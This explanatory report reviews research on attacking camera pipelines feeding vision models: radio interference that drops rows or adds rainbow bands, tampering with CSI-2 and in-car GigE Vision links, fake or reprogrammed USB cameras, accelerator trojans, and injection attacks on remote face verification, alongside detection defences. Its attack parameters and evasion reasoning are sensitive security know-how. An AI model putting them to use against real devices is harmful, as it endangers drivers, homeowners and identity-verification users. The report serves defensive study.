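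CSI-2 sends each row of pixels as a packet with a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. When the Raspberry Pi receives a row with too many errors, it discards the row and sets an error flag. It then writes the next good row in its place, so all later rows move up by one.

In the Bayer pattern, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. The ISP assigns colours by position, so it misreads a row that has moved to the wrong place. The table shows what happens when the receiver discards rows 2 and 5.

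| Place in the frame | Colours the ISP assigns | Row stored there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, green | Row 1 (blue, green) | Correct |
| 2 | Green, red | Row 3 (blue, green) | Swapped |
| 3 | Blue, green | Row 4 (green, red) | Swapped |
| 4 | Green, red | Row 6 (green, red) | Correct |

In the swapped rows, the ISP treats green readings as red or blue, and vice versa. Green values are usually the highest, so the band turns purple. Grey objects keep their colour because their three values are equal. Losing a second row restores the pattern and ends the band, so an attacker can set a band's position and height by timing two short pulses. Losing two consecutive rows does not swap the colours, because the filter pattern repeats every two rows.

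The discarded rows also leave the frame too short. The Raspberry Pi does not clear its image memory between frames, so the bottom rows still hold data from an earlier frame. The ISP then receives a normal-sized picture that contains both displaced and old data. The checksum detected the damage, but the later stages processed the frame anyway.

Jiang and colleagues produced controlled bands on eight devices, including two dashboard cameras, a Xiaomi home camera, a Google phone and a Baidu face-recognition door terminal. The attack's maximum distance ranged from 1.5 centimetres for the Baidu terminal to 8.2 centimetres for the Raspberry Pi. A directional antenna extended this to just over 30 centimetres.

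To measure the effect on models, the team displayed 100 street scenes on a monitor, filmed them with three of the cameras and injected one band into each picture. The attack changed the results of three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, in 83% to 93% of cases, and those of Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector, in 98.5%. Two face detectors failed in 80.4% and 76.3% of cases, far more often by missing a face than by finding a false one.

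These rates sound worse than they are, because an attack counted as a success if it hid, invented or mislabelled any object in the picture. Hiding one particular person is harder, though Jiang and colleagues did manage a few targeted attacks in ideal laboratory conditions. They also built a transmitter, less than 15 centimetres long and costing under $40, that an attacker could stick to the back of a dashboard camera and trigger over Bluetooth. On a camera mounted in a car, it made objects disappear, appear and change type.

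### Rainbow bands without lost rows

Better error handling would deal with lost rows, but interference can also alter a CMOS image without losing any. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) showed this with an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable between a Raspberry Pi and its OV5647 camera, a common 5-megapixel model. The researchers used a 3-watt amplifier and varied the strength of the radio signal in a regular pattern.

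Translucent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture when the signal was at 84.68 MHz and the rhythm was between 26.16 and 46.16 kHz. The bands moved further apart as the rhythm got faster, whereas a simple flicker on a rolling shutter would bring them closer together. Aliasing between the rhythm and the sensor's row rate might explain this, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test a mechanism. Because no rows were lost, they infer that the signal acts on the pixels themselves, before conversion to numbers. If so, the sensor calculates its checksum from data that are already false, and the receiver detects no error.

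The team recorded 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with and without the attack, and ran six object detectors on the recordings. The table gives recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) and mean average precision (a combined score for finding objects and labelling them correctly). Both range from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Recall, normal | Recall, attacked | Mean average precision, normal | Mean average precision, attacked |
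|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.513 | 0.775 | 0.632 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| YOLOv10 | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| YOLO11 | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.774 | 0.647 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.793 |
| DETR | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.657 |

Performance fell most for the YOLO models, which are the smallest versions in their families and the kind a manufacturer would choose for an embedded device. Faster R-CNN still found nearly as many objects as before. Six detectors are too few to tell whether size or design made the difference. YOLOv8 reported fewer objects, but its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, rose from 0.736 to 0.810.

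Researchers have found many of these effects by sweeping through frequencies until something malfunctions. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, a 2026 survey, calls for more theory and defensive work instead of adding to the list of vulnerable devices.

### How the ISP weakens or carries an attack

The ISP is designed to make pictures look right, and its processing sometimes interferes with an attack. White balance and gamma correction change the colours of an injected picture, so Ren and colleagues adjusted their images beforehand, using tests on a camera of the same type. Jiang and colleagues found that automatic changes in exposure and light sensitivity gave the real bands different colours from the simulated ones, and the detectors sometimes responded differently as a result. Shrinking and compressing a picture can also blur the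 fine detail of an adversarial pattern, unless the attacker has designed it with those steps in mind.

Other steps spread the damage. Demosaicing draws on neighbouring pixels, so one false reading affects those around it. Many cameras set their white balance on the assumption that a scene's colours average to grey. A large purple band shifts that average, and the correction can tint parts of the picture that the attack never touched. In the lost-row attack, the ISP itself creates the false colours, because the pixel values that reach it are mostly correct but in the wrong rows.

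Interference can also disturb the dark reference that the ISP subtracts from every picture.

### Detecting interference with covered pixels

Optically black pixels, the covered pixels that supply the dark reference, should give low and steady readings whatever is in the scene. Radio waves pass through the cover, so Ren and colleagues suggested checking these pixels for strange readings. In September 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues published a tested method for CMOS cameras.

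The researchers used a Raspberry Pi with the OV5647 and three other sensors. They sent attack signals of 25 to 100 MHz at 1 to 5 watts from 5 to 20 centimetres away, and varied the antenna angle, cable length and temperature. Most manufacturers do not give users access to the real black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and read their unprocessed values.

The attack made these readings vary far more, raising their average standard deviation from 1.5 in normal frames to 40.4 in attacked ones. Below 2 watts, the coloured stripes were barely visible in the picture, but the black pixels still registered the interference.

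The detector calculates the standard deviation for each frame and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit set for that sensor model. On the OV5647, its ROC-AUC was 99.6%, meaning a randomly chosen attacked frame would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one 99.6% of the time. Its equal error rate was 0.027. When the limit is set so that the two error rates are equal, the detector misses 2.7% of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 2.7% of normal ones. The abstract gives 0.027 as the lowest rate, but two other sensors had lower rates, 0.009 and 0.012. The fourth sensor had a rate of 0.042.

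The calculation takes about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on the Raspberry Pi. For comparison, the team tried a neural network, which was almost perfectly accurate but took 100 to 200 milliseconds, too slow for live video. A manufacturer could add the simpler test to the ISP's software or give device makers access to the black pixels.

### Can an attacker stay below the threshold?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that evasion is unlikely. It concerns a simpler test that compares the black pixels in each row with a threshold θ. Let N(x) be the probability that normal noise stays at or below x. If the attack raises the reading by δ, a row escapes detection with probability N(θ − δ). An attacker who changes r rows escapes in all of them with probability

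(N(θ − δ))^r

If each row has a 90% chance of escaping, 50 rows have a chance of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

This multiplication is valid only if the rows are independent, which the team assumes but does not test. Noise from a shared power supply can raise many rows together. If the 50 rows behaved like 10 independent groups, the attacker's chance would be 0.9^10, or 35%. If all the rows moved together, it would remain 90%.

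The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a normal row exceeds the threshold with probability ε, the chance of at least one false alarm among m rows is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 0.1%, checking all 1,944 rows of the OV5647 raises a false alarm on 86% of normal frames. Keeping false alarms to 1% of frames requires an ε of about 0.0005%, which means raising the threshold and missing weaker attacks.

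The paper also appears to define the threshold wrong, as θ = N⁻¹(ε) for a small ε. With ε at 1%, normal noise would exceed this threshold 99% of the time, so nearly every row would trigger an alarm. The formula should be N⁻¹(1 − ε). The error does not affect the measured results, because the team chose its working thresholds from the data.

The next table shows how the two requirements interact. It assumes independent rows, noise that follows a bell curve, and a threshold that causes false alarms in 1% of frames when all 1,944 rows count. Real sensor noise does not follow a bell curve exactly, so the figures are only a guide.

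| Rise in the black pixels' readings | Chance that one row escapes | Chance that 50 rows escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 99.97% | 98% |
| 2 standard deviations | 99.2% | 67% |
| 3 standard deviations | 92% | 1.6% |
| 4 standard deviations | 66% | Less than one in a billion |

An attack therefore goes from nearly undetectable to nearly certain to be detected within a narrow range of strengths. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that an attack weak enough to escape detection is too weak to do much harm. Their measurements support this for the purple stripes, but they used plain sine waves, not the rhythmic signal that causes the rainbow bands. The formula also covers only interference that raises the readings, but the attacks increased the number of unusually dark pixels as well as unusually bright ones. The standard deviation test can detect both.

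The team calculates that an attacker would have to fool 30 frames in a row to control one second of video, with a probability of 0.027^30, or about 10^−47. This assumes that the frames are independent. In practice, an attacker who finds a frequency and angle that escape detection can keep using them, so missed detections are likely to cluster. The door camera may also send only one picture to the backend, in which case the attacker's chance of success is 2.7%.

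False alarms are a more immediate problem. At 30 frames a second, a 2.7% rate produces about 49 a minute. The team proposes a majority vote over several frames, which would remove most of them but could also miss a short attack.

A more skilled attacker might switch the signal off whenever the sensor reads its black pixels. On the OV5647 at 30 frames a second, this would take a pause of roughly a tenth of a microsecond in every row. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test such precise timing. The black pixels also provide no information about a row that the receiver has discarded, because they are discarded with it. Counting the rows that arrive would be a simple additional check.

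### What the short distances mean

At 20 centimetres and 3 watts, the coloured stripes disappeared and the black pixels returned to normal. The team expects the required power to grow with the square of the distance. By that rule, an effect that takes 3 watts at 5 centimetres would take 120 kilowatts at 10 metres. A directional antenna would reduce the power needed, but the rule is unreliable so close to the source. The signals have wavelengths of 3 to 12 metres, and a small antenna's field weakens faster than the rule implies at distances much shorter than the wavelength.

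Present evidence suggests that a radio attack on a CMOS camera requires the attacker to reach the camera or leave a transmitter beside it. Such attacks are therefore of little concern for a person detector on an office ceiling. A door camera is more exposed, because any visitor can stand next to it with a transmitter in a bag. But the same visitor could also hold up a photograph, stick something on the lens or shine a flickering light into it. The black pixels would not register any of these, because their cover blocks light.

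## Can false images be inserted between camera and processor?

An attacker who can connect to the link between a camera and its processor can insert false images, because most embedded cameras send pixels without proof of where they came from. Radio interference can discolour or displace parts of a picture, but someone who controls the link can choose what the picture shows. Reaching a ribbon cable inside a sealed case takes tools and time, while an attacker targeting a USB camera needs only a free socket. If the camera is on a car's internal network, breaking into another computer on that network may be enough.

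### What the camera cable carries

CSI-2 is the most widely implemented interface for embedded cameras, according to the MIPI Alliance, the industry body that publishes it. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual wiring as a clock lane that sets the timing and one or more data lanes that carry the pixels. A data lane sends the image row by row in a high-speed mode, as a difference of 0.2 volts between two wires. Between rows, it switches to a low-power mode and carries control signals at 1.2 volts.

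Each row comes with a checksum, but the rule for calculating it is public, so anyone who can write a row can also write the matching checksum. The checksum lets the receiver detect a damaged row, but not verify who sent it. A message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed with a secret key, would let the receiver verify the sender. Standard CSI-2 has none, although the MIPI Alliance has published security extensions that add one.

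The hardware needed to exploit the gap is commercially available. *Signing Right Away* points to adapters built around a bridge chip that converts HDMI, the signal a computer sends to a monitor, into CSI-2. An attacker can play any video into the adapter. If the device signs its pictures in software to prove their origin, it will put valid signatures on the substituted ones too.

Swapping the source in a finished product poses two further engineering problems. The processor configures its sensor through separate control wires, so a substitute has to respond to those commands as the original would. The ISP also takes a raw Bayer mosaic as input, whereas HDMI delivers finished colour, so the attacker may have to convert the video back. A patient owner can solve both problems because the exchange doesn't depend on a secret.

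### Altering pixels as they pass

An attacker can also leave the real camera connected and change part of its output. Oyama and colleagues were the first to report such an attack on the CSI-2 data lane. Their device attaches to the lane through small capacitors and has two transmitters for each lane. When the two send opposite signals, they cancel and the camera's picture passes unchanged. When they send the same signal, they produce about 0.4 volts against the camera's 0.2. If the camera is sending the opposite bit, 0.2 volts of the attacker's signal remain, and if it is sending the same bit, the total is 0.6 volts, so the receiver reads the attacker's bit either way.

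In the experiment, the attack signal alternated between 0 and 1 at 500 MHz, while the camera's data ran at 960 MHz. The two never lined up exactly, so the attack overwrote only some of the bits and left a patch of noise in the top-left corner of the picture. Overwriting bits should break the row's checksum, but the target Raspberry Pi still delivered the altered pixels.

A small patch of noise would not make most models misclassify a picture, so the attack relies on a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. Oyama and colleagues simulated the noise patch, added it to 5% of the pictures in a traffic sign dataset, and gave those pictures a false label. The trained model classified 91% of normal pictures correctly. When the device injected the real patch, the model gave the false label in 83% of cases.

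A sticker on a road sign can also trigger a backdoor, but its size and position in the image change as the car approaches, while an injected patch stays in place. The researchers imagine an attacker who rents a shared car, connects the device and triggers it later by radio or GPS position. This attacker needs access to both the training data and the inside of the car. In the laboratory, the researchers also needed an oscilloscope to find the right moment in each frame.

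Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, avoided the backdoor. They observed that attackers normally have to add an adversarial pattern, however well disguised, to a stored picture beforehand. Their method instead injects a few light strips into the camera's data lane while the device is running. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, explain that an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, inserts the strips. A local search finds effective strips by trying small variations, without knowledge of the classifier's internals. The hardware can only produce strips of a single colour.

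Wu and colleagues built a more flexible version for USB cameras by placing a small Linux computer between the camera and the machine that runs an object detector. The small computer adds the same coloured pattern to every frame. This pattern, called a universal perturbation, works on most images, and the attacker can calculate it in advance.

To find it, they used the detector's own calculations. A detector proposes thousands of boxes, each with a confidence c that it contains an object and a set of probabilities p for the possible kinds of object. The researchers defined a score

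L = Σ σ(c) · σ(p)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They adjusted the pattern step by step, as with a printed patch, but here to raise L, within a fixed limit and with ever smaller steps. Raising L produces false objects, and lowering it removes real ones. Dividing L by the squared areas of the boxes makes the false ones smaller.

Unlike the strips, this attack requires full knowledge of the model, but the attacker doesn't have to print anything or worry about viewing angles. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which printed traffic signs fooled a vehicle only within half a metre of the camera.

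### A camera on a car's network

All these attacks require someone to touch the cable. That isn't necessary when the camera shares a network with other computers, as some cameras in cars do. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) considers a thief who wants to stop a vehicle safely to rob it. Sending commands to the brakes is difficult because they are on a separate network, the CAN bus, which modern cars protect with filtering gateways. It may be easier to send the driver-assistance system a false image of a stop sign so that it brakes the car.

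Peri and Wool assume that an attacker has already broken into another computer on the car's Ethernet network and can intercept the camera's traffic. They tested the rest of the attack on equipment in a Kia Niro, whose front camera used GigE Vision, a common standard for sending video over Ethernet. The standard has one channel for video, which is sent uncompressed, and another for controlling the camera. The link in the test car had no encryption or authentication.

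Each camera frame was 1936 by 1216 pixels at one byte per pixel, or about 2.35 megabytes. The camera first sent a leader packet with the frame's number, time, width and height, then split the image into about 263 packets of 9,000 bytes, each holding 4.6 rows on average. GigE Vision does not require the receiver to check that frame numbers increase. The camera maker's default software did not check, but a MATLAB tool raised an error when it received old frames.

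The researchers built a tool that could falsify the video in three ways:

- Full-frame injection replaces the whole picture. The tool orders the camera to stop, sends prepared frames that show a stop sign or red light, and then restarts the camera.
- Stripe injection replaces a horizontal band while the camera keeps running. The tool sends packets with the current frame's number just before the real ones arrive, and the receiver keeps the false rows.
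- Patch injection uses the same race but copies the band from the previous real frame and pastes only the sign into it, so the surroundings look almost right.

A stripe had to be 135 rows tall, about a ninth of the frame, for the researchers' detector to reliably recognise the stop sign, and 65 rows tall for the red light.

Peri and Wool ran the tool on the computer attached to the camera and counted an attack as successful if MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, detected the false sign. They did not test the break-in or the braking. They argue that other sensors would not protect the car, because driver-assistance systems often react to a confident detection from a single sensor.

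### What passive checks miss

Peri and Wool then tried to detect the false images without changing the camera's behaviour. Four of their checks tested the packets for wrong dimensions, jumps in frame number, incorrect timestamps, and timestamps that did not match the real time between frames. Another three compared the pictures and raised an alarm if two successive frames were almost identical, if the mix of colours changed suddenly, or if distinctive points in one frame had no match in the next.

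Together, these checks easily caught a basic attack that repeated a single false frame. The repeated picture and wrong timing revealed the attack throughout, and the sudden change of scene revealed it at the start and end. The attacker had copied values from real traffic, so the dimensions looked normal and the frame-number check missed the start of the attack. The frame-number check also raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet.

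A more careful attacker can copy the numbers and timestamps too, which leaves only the checks on the picture. The researchers tested these on 10,000 pairs of frames from their own car and 100,000 pairs from a public collection of driving videos. The colour check and the matching-points check both detected full false frames well. The colour check worked acceptably on stripes, but the matching-points check did poorly because a stripe contains few such points. Neither check did better than guessing on patches in the public videos, because a patch changes too little of the picture to stand out from normal traffic.

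### Changing the width of every frame

The researchers' better defence makes the camera's output unpredictable. A separate unit uses the control channel to ask for a slightly different width for each frame, chosen at random, and checks whether the frames that arrive have the right width. Because the Bayer pattern repeats every two pixels, the width must be even. With b random bits per frame, the possible widths are

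W = 1936 − 2k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1

Three bits give eight widths, from 1936 down to 1922 pixels. The loss of a few columns is hardly visible.

A full false frame prepared in advance will often have the wrong width in its leader packet, which raises an alarm. A stripe or patch does not trigger this check, because the real leader packet is still there, but the wrong width ruins the picture. Pixels travel as one continuous stream, and the receiver starts a new row whenever it has counted off the current width. Suppose the attacker prepared a sign for rows of V pixels, but the current frame has rows of W. A pixel in row n and column c then lands in column

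c + n · (V − W)

With a difference of 2 pixels, each row of the sign shifts 2 pixels further right than the row above. Over 135 rows, the bottom ends up about 270 pixels to the right of the top. With the largest difference, 14 pixels, the bottom shifts by nearly the full width of the frame. If V is smaller than W, the sign leans the other way.

The colours can change too. Shifts by an even number of pixels keep each value in the right kind of column, but pixels pushed past the edge of the frame continue on the next row, where the ISP reads red values as green, as it does after a lost row. A red stop sign then turns green. MobileNet recognised almost none of the signs when the widths didn't match, and for most of those it did recognise, the widths differed by only 2 pixels.

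The camera sometimes applies a new width one frame late, so the unit avoids false alarms by accepting either of the last two widths it requested. This weakens the check on full frames. An attacker who always sends frames 1936 pixels wide is caught only if neither request was for 1936, which has a probability of (1 − 1/2^b)². The table compares this probability with the rates that Peri and Wool measured on the road, and also gives the chance that a stripe or patch has the wrong width.

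| Random bits per frame | Possible widths | Full false frames detected, in theory | Full false frames detected, measured | Stripes or patches distorted, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 16–19% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 39–44% | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 69–75% | 87.5% |

A false frame therefore has a fair chance of passing, but one frame will not stop a car. Peri and Wool estimate that the system must see the sign continuously for 2.58 to 5.25 seconds, or at least 52 frames at 20 frames a second. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts before r successes in a row is

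1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^r

For a patch against the one-bit defence, p is ½, and the average wait for 52 successes is about 15 million years. Full frames pass the one-bit check three times out of four, so the same formula gives an average wait of only about a week. The real wait would be shorter, because each matching request lets two frames through. An attacker would set off many alarms in that week, but the short wait is still a good reason to use three bits, with which either attack would take longer than the age of the universe.

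For the road tests, the team recorded 26,232 frames in May and June 2024, on city streets and highways, by day and at night. With three bits, the longest run of undetected full frames would have lasted 0.2 seconds at 20 frames a second, and runs of that length had a probability of about 0.2%. The longest successful runs of stripes and patches lasted 0.15 seconds, with probabilities of 0.19% and 0.85%. All these runs are far shorter than the roughly 2.5 seconds needed to stop the car, although a shorter false detection might still make it brake briefly.

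These durations are converted from frame counts. The camera actually ran at 5 frames a second, so the four frames behind the 0.2-second figure took 0.8 seconds to record. The three-bit test of full-frame injection used only 1,040 false frames, so the 0.2% rate represents just one or two events.

A bigger limitation is that Peri and Wool assume the attacker can't read the control channel, where the requested widths travel unencrypted. They acknowledge that an attacker who can read it could prepare a version of the sign for each of the eight widths and send the right one. The assumption is generous, since full-frame injection already involves sending a stop command on that channel.

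The attacker may also be able to use the leader packet, which gives the frame's width before any pixels arrive and travels on the video channel the attacker already controls. If the stripe were low in the picture, the attacker would have a few milliseconds to read the width and choose the matching version. Peri and Wool rule out attackers who can capture and rebuild a whole frame in that time, but choosing from eight prepared stripes takes much less work, and they did not test it. They mention an authenticated connection as a more complete defence but consider it much more complex to add to existing cars.

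### False and reprogrammed USB cameras

A USB device reports its own type to the computer, which usually has no independent way to check it. The flaw in the Linux camera driver let a fake camera do damage by reporting a malformed video format. A fake camera can also send false images in a valid format.

In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk demonstrated how to feed false images to Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login. Windows Hello relies on infrared pictures, partly because an ordinary photograph or phone screen does not look like a face in infrared. Tsarfati built a USB device that identified itself as an infrared camera and sent a stored infrared picture of the computer's owner. The picture was well-formed and showed the right person, but no camera had captured it during the login.

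An attacker would need physical access to the computer and an infrared picture of the victim. Microsoft released a fix in July 2021. On computers with suitable hardware, an option called Enhanced Sign-in Security also restricts face login to trusted cameras.

A genuine camera can also become a false device. In 2025, the security company Eclypsium described an attack it called BadCam on webcams that run Linux internally. These webcams did not properly check that new firmware, the software stored inside a device, came from the manufacturer, so someone who had taken over a computer could rewrite the firmware of the webcam attached to it.

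The attack relies on a Linux feature called USB gadget, which lets a small computer act as a USB accessory to another computer. A reprogrammed webcam can use it to pose as a keyboard and type commands, or to pose as a disk or network adapter. Eclypsium warns that the infection can spread to any computer the camera is later plugged into. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove the malicious software, because it is in the camera.

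BadCam mainly gives an attacker control of the computer, but an attacker who has rewritten a webcam's firmware could presumably alter its pictures too. Inserting a false camera may therefore not require physical access, because a remote attacker who breaks into the computer could reprogram a camera that is already attached. Eclypsium demonstrated BadCam on two Lenovo webcams, and Lenovo released corrected firmware for them.

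### Trojans inside the accelerator

A genuine picture can still change after it reaches the processor and before the model uses it. Many embedded devices run their models on an accelerator, a circuit designed for the multiplications and additions of a neural network. The device maker may hire another firm to design this circuit, and that firm could then hide a hardware trojan, a malicious addition to the chip.

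*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes a hardware trojan that replaces input images. The trojan monitors the output values of one of the model's layers. To choose a trigger, the attacker runs 100 test images through the design and finds a range of values that rarely occur, between three and four standard deviations from the average. When a value falls in this range, the trojan replaces the next image with one stored in the chip, then resumes monitoring.

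In a test with 1,000 images, the trojan triggered 20 times. It increased the number of logic elements by 0.9% for a digit classifier and 2.1% for a classifier of small colour pictures, and barely affected their speed. An inspector who checked only the chip's size or speed would probably miss it.

However, the attacker cannot easily choose when the trojan acts, because natural images set it off. At a 2% trigger rate, a detector that processes 30 varied frames a second would show a false frame about every 1.7 seconds. Software that waits for several frames to agree would ignore most of these false frames. Ordinary accuracy tests could also reveal the trojan's effect, especially in a digit classifier that makes few mistakes. Odetola and colleagues suggest giving the design firm distorted test images, so that it chooses the wrong trigger values, or splitting the model's layers among several firms.

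Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, alter the image instead of replacing it. Their attack stores a universal perturbation in the device's memory and mixes it in at the model's first layer. That layer multiplies the pixels by a small grid of weights, called a filter, and adds up the results. The attack places rows of noise between the rows of the image and repeats each row of the filter, so the layer calculates

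filter × image + filter × noise = filter × (image + noise)

The result is the same as if the original picture had contained the noise. A program that checks pictures for adversarial noise before they reach the accelerator receives only the clean version. The attacker does not need to know the model's structure or weights, only what kind of task it performs. Sadi and colleagues demonstrated the method by simulating the accelerator and its software together.

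They call this a black-box attack, which correctly describes the attacker's access to the model, but the attacker still needs extensive control over the device. The attacker must insert the noise through a trojan in the hardware or software, or through malware with administrator rights that can change another program's memory. Someone with those rights could usually overwrite the model's answer directly. Adding noise is mainly useful for hiding the attack, because it leaves the stored model and the camera's picture unchanged.

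## What if the attacker controls the phone or computer that holds the camera?

An attacker who controls the device can replace the camera's picture and falsify most of what the device reports about itself. This matters most in remote face verification, which banks and government services use to check a new customer's identity online. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video, and the service's servers compare the two faces.

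Remote verification has the same layout as the door camera, but the device belongs to the person being verified. An attacker had to reach the victim's computer to fool Windows Hello with a fake USB camera. With remote verification, attackers can use their own phones at home for as long as they like, and the service has to accept pictures from an unknown camera.

### Presentation and injection attacks

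In a presentation attack, someone shows a genuine camera a false object, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a second screen. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data after capture and before it reaches the server. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, calls these Type 1 and Type 2 attacks. A Type 2 attack has to happen before the system extracts the facial features that it compares.

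A presented photograph is therefore authentic but not true, while an injected picture is not authentic, even if it shows the right person.

Each attack can pass a check designed for the other. Software for detecting presentation attacks looks for signs of a copy, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or glare on a screen. An injected recording of a real face has no such signs, because nobody held a copy in front of a lens. A check for injection is meant to confirm that the data came from the camera, and a photograph held up to the camera meets that condition.

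The test standards also treat presentation and injection attacks separately. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only presentation attacks, in which the attacker physically shows something to the camera. CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for injection attacks, excludes presentation tests. Passing a test under one standard is therefore no evidence that a system resists the other kind of attack.

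The defences overlap somewhat. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* say that a liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person in front of the camera, makes injection harder because the forged video has to pass it too, but that such checks don't cover every case.

Injection is also easier to scale than a mask attack, because software can repeat it, while someone with a mask has to sit in front of a camera for every attempt. Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, made this point in a talk covered by the trade news site Biometric Update in *Fraud, evolved* (2026). He considers injection slightly harder to set up at first.

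The injected material can be an unmodified recording, an altered one such as a deepfake, or an entirely artificial face. To impersonate a particular person, it has to look natural enough to pass the attack detector, pass the system's quality checks and match the victim's face. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, found that most fakes in the public datasets used to train detectors did not match the person they were meant to imitate. Detectors trained on those datasets therefore learn partly from fakes that the face comparison would have rejected.

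### Where false images enter

Schuckers and Allgrove spoke together at an industry conference in October 2026, as Biometric Update reported in *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). Allgrove said an attacker can insert false images in three places: in the camera feed, inside the app or device, and between the app and the remote system that makes the decision. He also divided the methods into six classes.

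| Method | Source of the picture | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Software virtual camera | False camera | A program poses as a camera |
| Hardware virtual camera | False camera | A separate device poses as a camera |
| External video capture card | False camera | An adapter feeds in a video signal from elsewhere |
| Mobile device emulator | False camera | A computer imitates a whole phone, including its camera |
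| Function hooking | Real camera, data replaced | Altered software intercepts the app's request for a picture and returns a different one |
| Man-in-the-middle | Real camera, data replaced | Someone on the data path swaps the picture in transit |

Allgrove said that emulators "mostly don't work" against injection detection. This is probably because an emulator has to imitate every part of a phone that an app might examine, and could get any of them wrong.

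The platform also matters. A web page can collect less information about a device than an installed app can, and on a computer, an attacker can choose from many programs that imitate a camera. On a phone, the attacker may have to remove the manufacturer's restrictions and know how to reverse-engineer apps. One passage of the ISO/IEC draft describes a virtual camera on a phone as difficult but possible, but another rules out software virtual cameras on phones altogether. According to Allgrove, most injection attacks target Android devices, although Apple's are vulnerable too.

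Vendors also disagree about how much of the data's path they are responsible for. Allgrove said some consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed it, which can leave no one responsible for it between the app and the server. An attacker may also bypass the app and send forged requests directly to the server, a problem that face verification shares with other connected devices.

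### What detection can see, and what the attacker can forge

Injection detection looks for signs of the injection method, such as a virtual camera, and for signs of forgery in the picture. The ISO/IEC draft recommends doing both, but acknowledges that an app cannot be sure its data come from the phone's real camera. An app gets almost all its information about the phone through the operating system, so the hardest case is an attacker who controls the operating system completely.

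**Device integrity checks** look for an emulator, an altered app or a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions ("rooted" or "jailbroken"). An attacker's operating system can hide these changes and return the results an unmodified phone would return. An altered app can skip the check and report that it passed. The service therefore needs evidence from hardware that the operating system cannot imitate, which hardware attestation is meant to provide.

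**Camera identity checks** compare the camera's name, resolution and settings with those expected for that model of phone. They catch careless attackers, but someone can copy all these details from a genuine phone. A test that is harder to fool is to send the camera a command, such as a change of focus, and look for the effect in the picture. The attacker then has to intercept the command and imitate the resulting blur at the right moment.

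**Motion checks** rely on the slight, constant movement of a hand-held phone. If the picture sways while the accelerometer readings show a phone lying on a table, the video probably came from another source. Argos Identity, an identity verification company, added a check of this kind in 2026. But the operating system also delivers the accelerometer readings, so the attacker can replace those too. The false readings have to match the video, which they would if both were recorded in the same session. An unpredictable instruction, such as "turn your head to the left", makes an old recording less useful.

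**Reflected light patterns** are even harder to predict. In the method Schuckers described, the phone's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the camera records their reflections in the user's eyes. The shapes have to appear in the video in the right order. The server can choose the order and encrypt it on the way to the phone, but the phone has to decrypt the shapes to display them, and an attacker who controls the operating system can read them then. The attacker still has to draw the correct reflections into a moving face fast enough to avoid a suspicious delay. Schuckers said this "really raises the bar" for attackers. Biometric Update's account includes no error rates for the method.

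Randomness works best against videos prepared in advance. The ISO/IEC draft gives more than a hundred orders as an example of enough variety. With 100 equally likely orders, a single prepared video has a 1% chance of matching in one attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so the service also needs to limit the number of attempts. An attacker using a live face swap doesn't have to guess the order, because they can follow each instruction as it comes. Such software varies widely in quality. Of two face-swapping apps that Schuckers showed, one matched the target in every frame and the other in none.

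Many services send all these signals to a server and weigh them together there, where the attacker can't tamper with the decision. But much of the evidence still comes from the attacker's phone. Combining the checks is useful mainly because the attacker has to make the forged signals consistent with one another. Few attackers also have the perfect control assumed here. Someone using ready-made tools may hide a virtual camera but forget to fake matching accelerometer readings.

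### Standards and certification

CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, a provisional technical specification for detecting biometric data injection attacks, in November 2024. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, gives an initial validity of three years. CEN is due to ask its members in late 2026, two years after publication, whether to turn it into a full European standard. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* described it as the only formal specification in operation for resistance to injection. The same article reports that ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity services, already makes injection testing compulsory.

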